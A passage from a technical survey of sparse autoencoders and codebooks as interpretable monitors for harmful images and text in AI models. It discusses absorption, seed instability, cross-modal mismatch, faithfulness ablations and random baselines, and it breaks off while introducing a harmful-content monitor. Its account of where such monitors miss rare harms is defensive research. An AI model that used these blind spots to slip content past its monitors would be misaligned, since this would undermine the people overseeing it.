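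The same thing could happen with pictures of weapons. Suppose any weapon contributes (1, 0) to the activation and a rifle adds (0, 1), so a picture of a rifle gives (1, 1). A "weapon" latent and a "rifle" latent can reproduce this exactly with a value of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing along the diagonal can do the same with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "rifle" latent that includes the weapon direction and a "weapon" latent that does not activate on rifles. TopK has a similar effect, because using one latent instead of two frees one of the k active latents to represent something else.

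Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, which is a problem for builders who want a wide dictionary to capture rare harms. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it counts a case only if the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. No SAE latent matched the linear probes at identifying first letters.

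More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million language model activations. Those trained on less data often had less absorption than the 500-million-activation reference.

This evidence comes from text, mostly from spelling, so absorption rates for images could be quite different. But absorption occurs when one concept implies another, which is common in images, since every rifle is a weapon and every stabbing is an act of violence. An auditor should measure recall separately for each kind of weapon, because a "weapon" latent that misses every rifle can still have 95% recall overall if rifles make up 5% of the weapon images in the test set.

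### Nested dictionaries

*Matryoshka SAEs*, named after Russian nesting dolls, make it costly for a general latent to stay silent. They order the latents and require the first m₁, the first m₂ and so on to reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones. If W₁:ₘ and z₁:ₘ are the directions and values of the first m latents, the reconstruction loss is

$$L = \sum_i \big\lVert h - W_{1:m_i}\, z_{1:m_i} - b \big\rVert_2^2$$

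Ghosh and colleagues, for example, used five nested dictionaries. With 16,384 latents in total, the smallest has 512 and the next has 1,536.

Suppose the smallest dictionary has a "weapon" latent but no "rifle" latent. On the rifle picture (1, 1), the squared error is 1 if the "weapon" latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Training now favors firing this latent on rifles, so the "rifle" latent in a larger dictionary needs to add only (0, 1).

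*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared ordinary and nested SAEs on a toy model of parent and child features. In the ordinary SAE, the parent latent did not activate when a child feature was active, a problem the nested SAE avoided. On Gemma 2 2B, nested SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than other SAE types and reconstructed activations competitively, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Nested SAEs take more compute to train, and another training run may still find different latents.

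Results on images are less encouraging. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a few latents could identify image classes across six datasets, using the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On CLIP, nested SAEs averaged 0.42 with one latent per class and 0.46 with five, while ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty averaged 0.48 and 0.55. The test didn't measure absorption, so nesting may still have reduced it, but a builder can't assume that a nested dictionary will make a better image monitor.

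### Splitting and mixing in codebooks

A quantizer that gives each input a single code can produce much the same result as absorption in an SAE, even though it has no sparsity penalty to cause it. If rifles have their own code, the "weapon" code never fires on rifles, because only one code can fire at a time. Using several codes may not fix this. Tamkin and colleagues' system picks the k codes most similar to the activation, so a general "weapon" code could be left out because k more specific codes are more similar.

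A single-code quantizer makes gaps in coverage easy to count. It assigns every labelled weapon image to exactly one code, so the codes' shares of these images add up to 100%. If an auditor has flagged codes covering 75% of the weapon images, the other 25% are on codes still to be examined. With an SAE, the latents' shares may not add up to 100%, because a weapon image may activate several weapon latents or none.

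Two numbers summarise how well codes match a concept. Perplexity, here calculated from a single concept's images, gives the effective number of codes for that concept. If the images are split across four codes in shares of 50, 25, 15 and 10%, it is about 3.3. *Purity* is the share of a code's images that show the concept. A code with 25 weapon images and 75 pictures of power tools has a purity of 25%, so flagging it would catch the 25 weapon images but also raise 75 false alarms.

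Codebooks can split one concept across several codes or mix several concepts in one code, as the results of Yang and colleagues and Eaton and colleagues, respectively, suggest. Tamkin and colleagues' state codes were much purer, but on a synthetic task. Reducing mixing can also increase splitting. For example, a larger codebook can separate weapons from power tools, but it may also divide the weapons among more codes.

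### The same recipe with another seed

Every SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the *seed*. If an SAE's latents were the model's true features, training with another seed should produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs from different seeds on a small language model, Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and saw the same data in the same order. They paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

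Only 42% of the latents were shared. For the larger Llama 3 8B and an SAE with 131,000 latents, 30% were. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other SAEs. Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firing well. But its closest partner in the other SAE fired on fragments of words.

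In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent is to recur in other SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and for each latent counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had one with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer. The average chance of recurring was 75%, well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

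The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they fired more weakly. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for these differences, still did less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction. This is only partly reassuring for a monitor, because a latent for a rare harm may have little effect on average performance. If latents that fire rarely also tend to be unstable for images, latents for rare harms may be among the least likely to survive retraining.

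Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents from different seeds lie in much the same low-dimensional region, even though their individual directions differ. Many pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and training with a different seed may produce a different pair. They tested this on synthetic data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 features recurred almost every time, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. A monitor that reads the whole region could therefore be more stable than one that reads a single latent.

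SAE latents can be unstable even when their descriptions are good or the SAE reconstructs activations well. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, yet automated descriptions could still predict the latents' firing well. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million activations from Gemma 2 2B. With 5 million activations, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2.2% of the latents met Paulo and Belrose's standard for a match, compared with 28.9% with 50 million.

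### Training for consistency

The choice of SAE affects stability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 1% of latents were unstable with an L1 penalty, but these SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs had 3 to 5% unstable latents, with reconstruction close to TopK's at similar levels of sparsity. Allowing more active latents in TopK SAEs raised the unstable share from 5% at K = 32 to 12% at K = 80. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8%.

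A builder can also combine several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from different seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones most likely to recur and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed almost as well.

Choi and colleagues changed the training method itself and tested it on image encoders as well as language models. They suspected the SAE's encoder, which estimates all the latent values in a single step and often gets them slightly wrong. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation h, it searches for the best values a, given the current dictionary W and bias b:

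$$a = \arg\min_{a \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - W a - b \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

It then keeps the latents that came out above zero and recalculates their values without the penalty before updating the dictionary. In the earlier example, where an L1 penalty shrank values of 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.5, the recalculation would restore the original values. It also penalizes latents that fire together for pointing in nearly the same direction.

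On CLIP, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 latents recurred across seeds, compared with about 4,000 for an SAE with an L1 penalty. Across two image encoders and two language models, ConSDL's matched directions had an average similarity of 0.84, 17.6% above the average of six SAE methods but only 1.9% above the best of them. ConSDL takes more computation than an ordinary SAE, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models.

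Synthetic tests support using stability across seeds as a sign of a dictionary's quality. Across methods and settings, dictionaries that agreed more closely between seeds also matched the true features more closely, with a correlation of 0.90. But a method could make the same mistake with every seed, so agreement doesn't prove that the features are real.

More consistent latents can also split concepts more finely. The ordinary SAE had one latent for beer bottles and related objects, while ConSDL had five similar latents for features such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Enlarging the ConSDL dictionary fourfold turned one "Golden Retriever" latent into six, including ones for fur, tails and muzzle shapes, while ordinary SAEs kept almost the same latent. To cover guns, an auditor might have to flag separate latents for barrels, triggers and grips, and the grip latent might also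 fire on power drills.

### Flagged entries after retraining

Latents have no natural order, so latent 4,071 in the old dictionary is unrelated to latent 4,071 in the new one. If an auditor has flagged 20 latents and they recur at the 42% rate that Paulo and Belrose found, about eight will have a close match after retraining. At ConSDL's rate on CLIP, about fifteen would.

If a latent has no match in the new dictionary, several other latents may still cover parts of its concept. But the auditor has to find and name those latents and set new thresholds. Even a matched latent needs its recall checked again, because a new, more specific latent may have absorbed some of its cases. The labelled images and near misses are more useful in the long run than the list of flagged entries, because the auditor can run them through any new dictionary. It also makes sense to keep the same dictionary unless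 the underlying model changes.

Codebooks need the same check, even when the encoder is frozen, because k-means can give different groups from different starting points. If the encoder trains with the codebook, each run produces its own vector space, so comparing the codes' vectors isn't enough. A builder can instead run the same images through both systems and see which codes group the same images together. For each old code, the overlap is the number of images it shares with its closest new code, divided by the number assigned to either code. Choi and colleagues similarly compared SAE latents by the inputs that activate them, and the methods ranked in the same order as when they compared directions.

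Codebooks might be fairly stable, since TopK dictionaries became more stable as fewer latents fired at once, and a codebook can be limited to one active entry at a time. But codes and latents are trained differently, so the stability of codebooks needs to be tested directly.

### When a picture and its name fire different entries

If a photograph of a bomb and the word "bomb" activate different codebook entries, an auditor who flags only the image entry will miss the text. An entry can also activate for both images and text but represent a different concept in each.

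In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) examined both problems in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained SAEs on image patches and text tokens together, had language models describe what activated each latent in images and in text, and compared the descriptions. At layer 5, 77% of the latents with a usable description had one for both images and text, but the two descriptions agreed for only 29% of these. One latent in a modified SAE fired on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire". An auditor who named this latent from the pictures alone would wrongly explain every alarm it triggered on text.

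Their modified version, the *structured SAE*, tries to make each latent cover one coherent part of a picture. It first groups patches into regions, using how much attention they pay to each other and how close together they are. One penalty then discourages a latent from firing in many regions:

$$L_{\text{es}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{g=1}^{G} s_j^g\Big)^2$$

Here N is the number of latents, G is the number of regions, and s is the square root of the number of patches in region g on which latent j fires. If a latent fires on four patches, its term is 2² = 4 when they are all in one region and (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16 when they are in four different regions. A second penalty encourages solutions in which few latents fire in each region.

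The structured SAE used about 180 to 215 latents per token instead of 256, and its reconstructions still captured over 99% of the variation. At layer 15, the average overlap between a latent's patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594. However, some improvement was expected because the test regions came from the same grouping method that the training penalties used. In an ablation, patches in the same region had less similar sets of active latents than in the ordinary SAE, with an overlap of 0.153 instead of 0.199. This could worsen splitting within a single object.

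The effect on agreement between images and text depends on how it is counted. Among latents with both kinds of description, agreement rose at every layer tested. But fewer latents had both, so the share of all describable latents with matching meanings rose only at layer 5:

| Layer | Latents with both descriptions | Of these, descriptions agree | Share of all describable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
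| 5 | 77% → 72% | 29% → 34% | 23% → 24% |
| 10 | 77% → 48% | 33% → 37% | 25% → 18% |
| 15 | 68% → 40% | 32% → 35% | 22% → 14% |
| 20 | 66% → 55% | 31% → 32% | 20% → 18% |

Each cell gives the figure for the ordinary SAE first, then the figure for the structured one. With either SAE, an auditor would usually need to name and test a latent separately for images and text.

### One codebook for several modalities

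Chen and colleagues designed CodeBind so that different modalities would use the same codes. It covers nine modalities, including text, images, audio, depth maps and thermal images. It splits each non-text input's vector into a shared part, for meaning that other modalities can also express, and a specific part, for details such as the texture of fur. Text has only a shared part. All the shared parts use one codebook of 1,024 codes, while each modality's specific part uses its own codebook of 256.

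Each code has only 8 numbers, so the system splits a vector into several pieces and assigns a code to each. As with residual codes, a small codebook can represent many vectors by combining codes. But each code describes only one piece of the vector, so the concept "weapon" may correspond to a combination of codes rather than a single code.

Sharing the codebook improved CodeBind's classification accuracy on some tests. Compared with separate codebooks, a shared one raised accuracy from 56.1% to 59.3% on a set of indoor depth maps and from 90.3% to 97.2% on thermal images. On another set of depth maps, both versions scored 45.7%. The shared codebook accounts for only part of CodeBind's largest gains. On the thermal images, ImageBind, the system CodeBind builds on, scored 46.6%, compared with CodeBind's 97.2%, but a version of CodeBind with no codebook reached 94.5%.

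An auditor cares more about whether the modalities use the same codes. In a simpler version with 256 shared codes, Chen and colleagues found that photographs and depth maps both used most of the codes, and only a small share were used mainly by one modality. The two also used similar codes for the same type of room. This is encouraging, but a code that both modalities use can still mean different things in each, as the pug latent did. An auditor could test for this by naming a code from the photographs that activate it, then checking whether the name predicts which depth maps activate it.

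Chen and colleagues train a separate set of codebooks for each modality they add to images and text. The "shared" codebook for images, text and audio differs from the one for images, text and depth, so an auditor would have to name the entries in each. A monitor that read only the shared codes could also miss visual details. The modality-specific parts of image vectors predicted lighting, texture and background colour better than the shared parts did, and they might also hold the details that distinguish a real wound from stage make-up.

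## Testing whether the entries show what the model uses

A codebook entry can have an accurate name and activate on every instance of its concept even though the model doesn't use it. A monitor can still raise accurate alarms with such an entry. But an auditor who wants to report that the model detected a weapon, or refused because of it, needs evidence of faithfulness, meaning that the model uses the entry. Some of that evidence comes from where the codebook is placed, and the rest has to come from experiments.

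### What the latents leave out

Suppose the first two numbers in an activation stand for "knife" and "person", and a third is 0 for a stage prop and 0.2 for a real blade. A picture of an attack with a real knife gives (0.8, 0.6, 0.2), and a stage scene with a prop gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). An SAE that runs beside the model and has latents for only the first two directions gives 0.8 and 0.6 for both. It reproduces 96% of the attack activation's squared length, but the model still receives the third number and may refuse one picture and describe the other because of it. That difference is in the reconstruction error, so an auditor who reads only the latents can't see it.

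If a codebook is the only path to the later layers, it might map both pictures to the code (0.7, 0.7, 0). The codebook then loses the same information as the SAE, but the later layers don't receive that information either, so the model can't act on a difference hidden from the auditor.

To estimate how much an SAE misses, a builder can feed its reconstruction to the later layers in place of the original activation. If p(t) is the model's original probability for the next word fragment t and q(t) the new one, the usual measure of the change is the KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same:

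$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) uses this measure to certify SAEs layer by layer. On deduction problems, reconstructions at layer 24 changed the predictions less than reconstructions at layer 12 did, and the layers that were easier to certify also lost less accuracy on three other tasks. The builder of a monitor should measure the divergence separately on harmful images. The third number in the example matters only for pictures of blades, so losing it would hardly change an average over ordinary photographs.

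### What a code in the path leaves open

If later layers receive information only through a code, the code limits what they can use, but they may still ignore it or treat two codes alike. Tamkin and colleagues had to swap codes to show that their state codes affected the model's predictions.

A code's name can also be wrong even if the model uses the code. Suppose a code covers pictures of knives on kitchen counters and an auditor names it "knife". Later layers may respond only to the kitchen, in which case the auditor would be wrong to conclude that the model detected a knife.

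The guarantee also fails if information can bypass the codes, as it does through the residual stream when only the attention heads have codebooks. Changing Zhao and colleagues' whole-image code couldn't change the answer, because the language model never receives that code.

### Changing an entry without losing the error

The basic test of use is to change an entry and see whether the output changes. *Ablation* switches the entry off, and *replacement* gives it the value it has on another input. With an SAE, it matters how the builder puts the edited activation back. Write D for the matrix of latent directions, b for the bias and r for the reconstruction error, so that h = b + Dz + r. If z′ holds the edited latent values, the obvious choice is to pass on b + Dz′. But this also deletes r, so the output may change because of the lost error and not because of the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues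 recommend keeping the error:

$$h' = b + Dz' + r = h + D(z' - z)$$

Suppose a TopK SAE encodes the activation (0.8, 0.6) from before and keeps one latent, "knife", at 0.8. The reconstruction is (0.8, 0) and the error is (0, 0.6). Suppose also that the model's refusal depends only on the second number. If we switch off "knife" and pass on only the new reconstruction, the activation becomes (0, 0). The refusal disappears, so "knife" seems to have caused it. The error-preserving edit adds the error back, which gives (0, 0.6), and the refusal stays.

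When a codebook runs beside the model, replacing one code with another means adding the difference between the new code and the old one to the activation. This preserves the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that the old code didn't capture. If the later layers receive only the codebook's output, this error never reaches them, so the edit doesn't need to preserve it.

Even if the error is kept, the edited activation may not resemble any the model normally produces. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore suggest further controls, including edits of the same size in other directions and replacement values taken from real inputs. If deleting "weapon" stops a refusal, but deleting a random component of the same size does too, the result is weak evidence that the refusal depended on "weapon". The builder should also check that unrelated answers stay the same.

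Whether editing an entry changes the output doesn't by itself establish whether the model uses that entry. An edit can act through a route that the model doesn't normally use, as in the case that Lamsiyah and colleagues constructed with inputs A and B. A model may also use an entry but produce the same output without it, because another layer holds the same information.

### Choosing where to measure

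A latent usually fires in many places, and most studies measure the effect of ablating it where it fires most strongly. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) shows that this can make two dictionaries look more different than they are. Noël trained six TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting weights, changing one training choice each time, so that latents with the same number stayed comparable. For any two of these SAEs, only 13.9% of latents fired most strongly on the same token, compared with the 3.5% expected from picking at random among the tokens where each latent fired.

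When Noël measured each SAE at tokens selected for that SAE, differences between SAEs on particular latents made up 7.6% of the variance in the measured effects. When all SAEs were measured at the same tokens, this figure was indistinguishable from zero. On Gemma 3 1B, the same change lowered it from 11.9% to 2.4%. Dividing the effect by the size of the edit, or dropping special tokens, could also reverse the result of a comparison.

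A "weapon" latent may fire on dozens of image patches. To compare two dictionaries, a builder should ablate their latents at the same patches and report which patches were used.

### Reading a latent's role from the weights

Part of what a latent does can be worked out without running any inputs. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare each latent's weights with the model's own word vectors. If latent i has encoder weights wᵢ and direction dᵢ, they compute two scores for each word fragment t:

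$$s_{\text{in}}(t) = w_i \cdot E_t, \qquad s_{\text{out}}(t) = \mathrm{norm}(d_i) \cdot U_t$$

Here E_t is the model's input vector for t, U_t is the vector it uses to score t as an output, and norm is the rescaling it applies before scoring. Fragments with a high s_in tend to activate the latent, and those with a high s_out become more likely when the latent is active.

Liu and Deng counted a latent as semantic if its top ten fragments were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on few fragments. By the output score, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models passed, averaged over layers. The share depends on the cut-offs, which they set at the median of one layer, but many latents evidently don't promote any recognisable word. Some may instead affect which positions the next layer's attention heads attend to, which Liu and Deng estimate from the weights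 in a similar way. For example, a latent that fires on knives could mainly direct those heads to a patch.

They tested the semantic latents by ablating 100 per layer. They compared each with a partner latent from the same layer that fired at the same position with equal strength but had no coherent set of words. Removing the semantic latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs. The median change in the score of the latent's top word was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the partners. This is good evidence that the weights predict real effects on output words.

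In a multimodal model, the output score would work unchanged for latents in the language model. The input score needs a fixed list of input vectors, which continuous image patches don't provide. A model that receives images as codes, such as Apertus 1.5, would have such a list.

### SAEs with random parts

A measure of whether an SAE has found real features should give a low score to an SAE that can't find them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested this on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four kinds of SAE all reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. An SAE could therefore reproduce most of the variation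 and still have no latent for a rare harm.

They then trained SAEs on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B with 160 latents active on average. "Probing" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, where guessing gives 0.50. "Editing" measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

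| SAE | Variation explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions of the latents did no better at distinguishing the two SAEs. A language model given these descriptions predicted whether a text activated a latent with about 90% accuracy for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the one kept near its random initialization.

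Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. That seems right, but their summary that random baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. They use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. Across models, layers and SAE types, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variation explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

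The best-performing baseline was also only partly random, since training could change its directions as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. If s is the starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, then 0.8s + 0.6u is allowed and has a similarity of 0.6 with u. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, this leaves a lot of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most about 0.31 with u. Probing scores fell only to 0.64 and editing scores to 0.68, so their objection still holds in a weaker form.

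Scores on their editing measure also fall in a narrow range for some models. The measure averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving the other facts unchanged, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one failed baseline explained none of the variation and still scored 0.485, while the fully trained SAEs scored about 0.53.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the frozen SAEs still train their other parts on real activations. It also cites a test that did distinguish frozen SAEs from trained ones. The test used a few latents to control how a language model identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something, and random directions did much worse.

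For images, Korznikov and colleagues only compared example pictures by eye. Some latents of SAEs trained on CLIP were clearer than those of SAEs with random weights, but many at the middle layers were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues' test, which changes one attribute of a picture, distinguished trained image SAEs from untrained ones, so it is a better choice for a monitor.

Causal measures need random controls too. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted the latents with an estimated effect on the output above a fixed threshold. A trained SAE had 328. Giving it random directions reduced the count to 225, but giving it a random encoder raised the count to 3,040, because nearly every latent then fired. A large number of "causal" latents therefore does not show that a dictionary is good. A latent can also match a known feature's direction and have no causal effect.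 *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found three such latents, each with a cosine similarity above 0.999.

The same control can show whether a detector needs a trained dictionary. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used SAE latents to detect traces of fine-tuning in a model, and a random dictionary of the same width detected them about as well. The paper tested only one random dictionary, but the same comparison is worth running on a harmful-content monitor. If random directions catch as many harmful images as the trained latents do, the latents' names don't explain why the monitor works.

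### SAEs on random networks

A different check randomises the model and trains the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). In many settings, descriptions of the latents predicted when they fired about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that SAEs explained about the same share of the variation in a small model before and after training.

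A likely reason is that a random network still preserves the identity of the input word. An SAE can then find a latent that fires on "doctor", and a description of that latent will be accurate even though the network has learned nothing. In a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

Heap and colleagues did find that latents in the deeper layers of trained networks fired on a wider range of words, while those in random networks still fired on only one or a few. The description scores also separated trained from random networks better when the models were small.

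Other methods separate trained models from untrained ones more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in raw activation values, without an SAE. None of 175 features passed its threshold in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5 4B and Gemma 3 4B, while 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. An unsupervised search of all three untrained models found one candidate, whose words had nothing in common.

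Checking whether a latent recurs across seeds can also help an auditor judge it. The stable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 mattered more to its predictions than the unstable ones, and they tended to be less tied to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones.

An untrained vision encoder presumably still passes along colours and edges, so an SAE trained on its activations could have a latent that fits the description "red patches" well. If that latent fires on pictures of wounds as reliably as the monitor's "open wound" latent, the monitor's latent may not reflect anything the encoder learned.

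### Codes and latents on the same task

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* compares the codes of a codebook system, CLVQ-VAE, with the latents of a cross-layer SAE by removing them. CLVQ-VAE runs beside a language model. It replaces each word's activation at one layer with one of 400 codes, and a decoder uses the codes to predict the activations at a later layer. The SAE makes the same prediction from at least 24,576 latents.

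For each text, the researchers found the word that contributed most to the model's classification and looked up its code. They removed the code's direction from the vector for the whole text, using the same projection as *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, then checked how often a small classifier trained on intact vectors still gave the right label. For the SAEs, they removed all directions spanned by the encoder weights of the ten most active latents. The table shows the drop in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy. The one-layer versions reconstruct the layer they read.

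| Task and model | CLVQ-VAE | One-layer codebook | Cross-layer SAE | One-layer SAE | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 93.2 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 74.7 | 28.6 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 35.6 | 7.6 | 43.5 | 10.6 | 6.0 |
| Film reviews, LLaMA-2 | 13.3 | 11.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 14.1 |
| Film reviews, Qwen2.5 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 22.8 |
| Jigsaw toxicity, RoBERTa | 32.8 | 1.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 | 38.3 |
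| Jigsaw toxicity, BERT | 18.0 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Jigsaw toxicity, LLaMA-2 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Jigsaw toxicity, Qwen2.5 | 30.1 | 28.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 23.6 |
| AG News topics, RoBERTa | 86.4 | 86.1 | 54.9 | 81.8 | 46.7 |
| AG News topics, BERT | 13.0 | 10.0 | 55.2 | 64.4 | 10.5 |
| AG News topics, LLaMA-2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| AG News topics, Qwen2.5 | 15.1 | 19.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 15.0 |

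CLVQ-VAE had a larger effect than the cross-layer SAE in ten of twelve cases and the largest effect of any method in five. On toxic comments with RoBERTa, removing its code cut accuracy from 91% to 61%, while removing the SAE's directions had no effect, though ordinary clustering had a still larger effect than the codes. On news topics with BERT, the SAEs had much larger effects, and removing the one-layer SAE's directions left accuracy at 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

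To check that the effect was specific to the chosen code, the researchers also tried removing other codes that were in use elsewhere. Removing the chosen code hurt performance more in eight of nine cases. For RoBERTa on toxic comments, accuracy was 61% without the chosen code and 89% without a different one. The researchers favoured control codes far from the chosen one, which makes the test easier to pass, but the result is still the paper's best evidence that its codes pick out something relevant to toxicity.

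### Unequal removals

The largest effects in the table are suspicious. On film reviews, removing the code from RoBERTa's vectors left accuracy at 6%. There are only two labels, so a classifier that had just lost the information would be right about half the time, but this one chose the wrong label almost every time.

A large component shared by all the vectors could cause this. Suppose the first number in every text's vector is about 10, and the second is positive for good reviews. One good review has the vector (10, 1), and its code is (10, 2). Projecting out the code's direction removes nearly the whole vector and leaves about (0.2, −1.0). The second number is now negative, so the classifier calls the review bad.

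The codes seem to share a large component in some cases. For RoBERTa on news topics, the average cosine similarity between codes was 0.91. Removing an unrelated code cut accuracy from 73% to 29%, while removing a random direction cut it only to 69%.

The length of the part removed matters more than the number of directions removed, which is ten for the SAEs and one for the codebook. The SAEs start by subtracting the average activation, so their encoder weights are less likely to point along the shared component. Removing ten of their directions could therefore take away much less than removing one code. The paper doesn't report these lengths, so the near-zero SAE results on LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5 don't show that the latents were irrelevant. Removing directions from a second SAE design also had almost no effect in five of six cases on these models, but it reduced Qwen2.5's accuracy on toxic comments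 by 16.4%.

The test also measures a separate classifier rather than the language model's answer, so it can show that a direction carries information about toxicity, but not that the language model uses it. A stronger comparison would remove components of equal length for codes and latents, then run the rest of the language model.

### What people and language models could read from the codes

In a human study, 14 people looked at word clouds for 19 film reviews. Each cloud showed the words that shared a concept with the review's most important word. Without seeing the review, participants guessed whether the model had called it positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model's answer 78% of the time when the concepts came from CLVQ-VAE and 54% when they came from clustering. Participants also agreed with each other more with CLVQ-VAE, scoring 0.86 against 0.59 on a scale where 1 is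 perfect agreement.

The model had misclassified about half of these reviews, so the true sentiment alone would have matched its answer only about half the time. The word clouds from the codes therefore conveyed something about the model's answers, including its mistakes. But the study didn't include SAEs, so it can't show that people interpret codes better than SAE latents. It also covered only one task with two possible answers.

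The same word can get different codes in different texts, so the codes partly reflect the model's answer. In RoBERTa, "entertainment" in a negative review got a code with 91% of its words from negative reviews, while in a positive review it got a code with 97% of its words from positive reviews. Such a code helps predict the model's answer, but it may not reveal what in the text led to it.

Four language models judged all the methods, including the SAE. They rated each concept from 1 to 3 on how well it supported the model's prediction. CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, the one-layer codebook 1.82, the cross-layer SAE 1.80 and clustering 1.68. The differences are small, and the judges agreed only weakly on news topics. CLVQ-VAE's reported win rate of 66.7% is how often its average rating beat another method's, not how often judges preferred one of its concepts. These codebooks were initialized with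 a different form of k-means than those in the removal test, so the two sets of results come from different codes.

### A side path in the decoder

CLVQ-VAE's decoder receives both the codes and the activations before quantization, so it could predict the later layer well even if the codes carried little information. The researchers included the activations so that the codes could specialise in broad concepts while the activations supplied the details.

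They also trained a version whose decoder received only codes. Compared with the full version, its codes were more alike in eight of nine cases, and removing them had less effect in seven. With BERT on toxic comments, accuracy after removal was 88% for the codes-only version and 74% for the full one. With RoBERTa on toxic comments, accuracy after removal was lower for the codes-only version, at 52%, than for the full one, at 61%.

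The side path usually produced more distinct codes that had more effect on the classifier. But with the side path, the decoder's accuracy no longer measures what the codes contain. To find out how much of the later layer the codes account for, an auditor would have to look at the error of the codes-only version.

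## Turning image codes into alarms for harmful content

To turn a list of codes into a monitor, someone must decide which codes should raise an alarm. The most complete published example for images is Q-MLLM, which Zhao and colleagues built with 128 whole-image codes and 16,000 patch codes. They tested it on thousands of harmful photographs and reported the results in enough detail to show where the alarms succeed and why.

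### Labelling the codes

Zhao and colleagues trained the codebooks on captioned pictures with the loss

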